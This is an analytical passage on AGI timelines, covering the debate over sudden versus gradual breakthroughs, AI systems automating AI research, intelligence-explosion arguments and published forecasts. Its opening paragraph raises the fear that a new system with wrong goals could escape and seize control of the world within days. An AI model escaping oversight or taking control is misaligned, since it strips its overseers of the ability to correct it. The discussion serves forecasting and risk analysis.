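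If one idea is missing, models will keep getting better at particular kinds of work without becoming general scientists until somebody finds it. The idea might be a way for a model to revise its own concepts as it gains experience. The first system to have it would also have all the abilities of earlier models. It would know far more than any person, think faster and consider far more at once. It might be as crude an example of its kind as GPT-2 was of language models, and still be the most capable mind in existence. The writer fears that such a system, if it had the wrong goals, could escape and gain control of the world within days. Regulators would have little to act on, because the decisive event would be a researcher having an idea.

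That story is most plausible if the missing idea is something developers can add to an existing model. An idea that replaces language models altogether, as Byrnes expects, would not start with their knowledge. And companies can try an addition to existing models in a weak form first.

A commenter made this last point in reply. Reasoning models were arguably the largest public breakthrough of recent years, and they arrived gradually. OpenAI had some kind of prototype by November 2023, about ten months before it released o1 in preview. Even the transformer was less sudden than it looks in hindsight, because earlier papers had combined its central mechanism, attention within a text, with older methods. Companies usually test an idea on small models before they pay for a large training run, so they get some warning of what it does.

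The commenter, who was arguing for gradual progress, still gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough over roughly a month will take AI from well below "very powerful" to very powerful. They gave another 40% or so to a milder version, in which very powerful AI arrives while a method invented within the previous year is making progress much faster than usual. The commenter called these numbers guesses, but they leave only about half of the probability for a path with no such acceleration.

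Byrnes expects a sharper jump than either of them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a new kind of AI, one that learns as the brain does, would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two years, and possibly within a single training run. This is mainly because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which such an AI would have. He adds that it would not learn by imitating human text, which gave language models useful skills early. It would have to work everything out for itself, so he expects it to be unimpressive for a long time, and to have solved the hard part by the time it could do original intellectual work. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games from scratch. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, and very little more to get it far beyond any human.

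He also challenges people who expect a gradual rise to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of one. More speed, more copies and larger networks would all be available at once, and developers could search some 100,000 published neuroscience papers for tricks.

One candidate is the need for feedback from the world. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can play and score a game in seconds. Someone learning to run a company or a laboratory has to wait for customers to respond and cells to grow. People manage with little feedback, so a brain-like AI might too. But people take decades to learn this way, and Byrnes's estimate that the AI could get the same education in a couple of weeks is one of his least supported. His argument shows that a sharp jump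 is possible if the missing idea is a new way of learning. It gives much less reason to expect a jump from an improvement to language models.

### Whether AI will find the missing ideas

All these estimates assume that people, rather than AI systems, look for the breakthrough. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

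If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go $1/(1-0.26)$, or 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to lead half of the work to double the pace, and nine tenths of it to make research ten times as fast. The calculation leaves out the help Claude gives with work that people lead, and the experiments people would not have run without it. Even so, 1.35 is just inside the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR estimated for the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

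Leading a piece of work is also different from having the idea behind it. People still chose the questions for both OpenAI's "research intern" and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Byrnes expects language models to help find the next kind of AI only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are some evidence against his view, because models found combinations of known ideas that specialists had missed. AI may well find the missing idea if it is a combination of that sort, but its record so far gives little reason to expect it to find a new concept.

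AI might also lead to the idea indirectly. Scaling up today's methods could make each researcher several times more productive without replacing any of them, and they might then find the missing parts sooner. This could work even if the AI isn't original, but only if the search is limited by researchers' time.

Forecasts of runaway progress disagree on this point. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software becomes more efficient with how fast research effort has had to grow to sustain that improvement. If doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, then once AI does the research, the same chips can run more than twice as many automated researchers. They bring about the next doubling sooner, and progress keeps accelerating. If doubling effort less than doubles efficiency, each doubling takes longer and progress slows.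 Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, so progress would keep accelerating once AI does the research.

Gundlach's experiments cast some doubt on this. They found that the many small improvements since 2017 add up to surprisingly little, and that 88% of the gains they could account for (in orders of magnitude) came from two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla laws. Both help more at larger scale, so part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from old ideas helping more as companies buy more compute. To that extent, Forethought's comparison attributes to researchers gains that came from chips, and a company with a million automated researchers but no more chips would improve its software more slowly than past progress suggests.

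Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that many past improvements depended on scale, but says this can count for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. Josephson thinks it counts against one. In his team's tests on a reduced GPT-2, three techniques that work at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold saving, while the largest gains on record needed a lot of compute to discover and confirm. He reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Both could be right, in which case automated researchers would make faster progress on a fixed stock of chips until they ran out of ideas that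 can be confirmed in medium-sized experiments.

The median estimate of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that algorithms would improve by five to six orders of magnitude in the year after AI fully automates AI research. In effective compute, that is around three quarters of the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which took nearly five years. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) is a debate about whether human-level AI could bring six years' worth of progress, the distance from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos, in a single year. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, has been sceptical because he thinks most progress today depends on compute and on data from human experts, and that having many more researchers would not by itself multiply either.

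Patel's objection seems strong against Greenblatt's figure but weaker against a smaller one. Even doubling or tripling the pace would considerably shorten the wait for a missing idea, if automated researchers are looking for it.

### What current forecasts are forecasts of

Published dates for AGI range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they refer to different systems. Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this very unlikely, but gives a more than 50% chance that systems at least that capable will arrive within ten years.

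The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, an AI that can take over coding, for which it now requires a time horizon of one year at an 80% success rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon at 80% success is about a fifth of METR's figure of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, reaching a work-year would take a little over nine more doublings, which would happen in 2029 at a steady pace.

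The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, gets much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that could run an AI laboratory would not qualify if it were a mediocre barrister or therapist. Judging by recent benchmark results, the institute also thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

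Someone could therefore consistently expect AI to take over coding in 2029 and AGI to arrive in 2050. But they would have to believe that two decades of research with automated programmers would not bring AI up to a high professional standard in the remaining occupations. That is plausible if the search for new ideas is limited by compute, by slow feedback from the world, or by the need for a kind of insight that AI can't supply. It is much less plausible if Forethought and Greenblatt are even roughly right about the loop.
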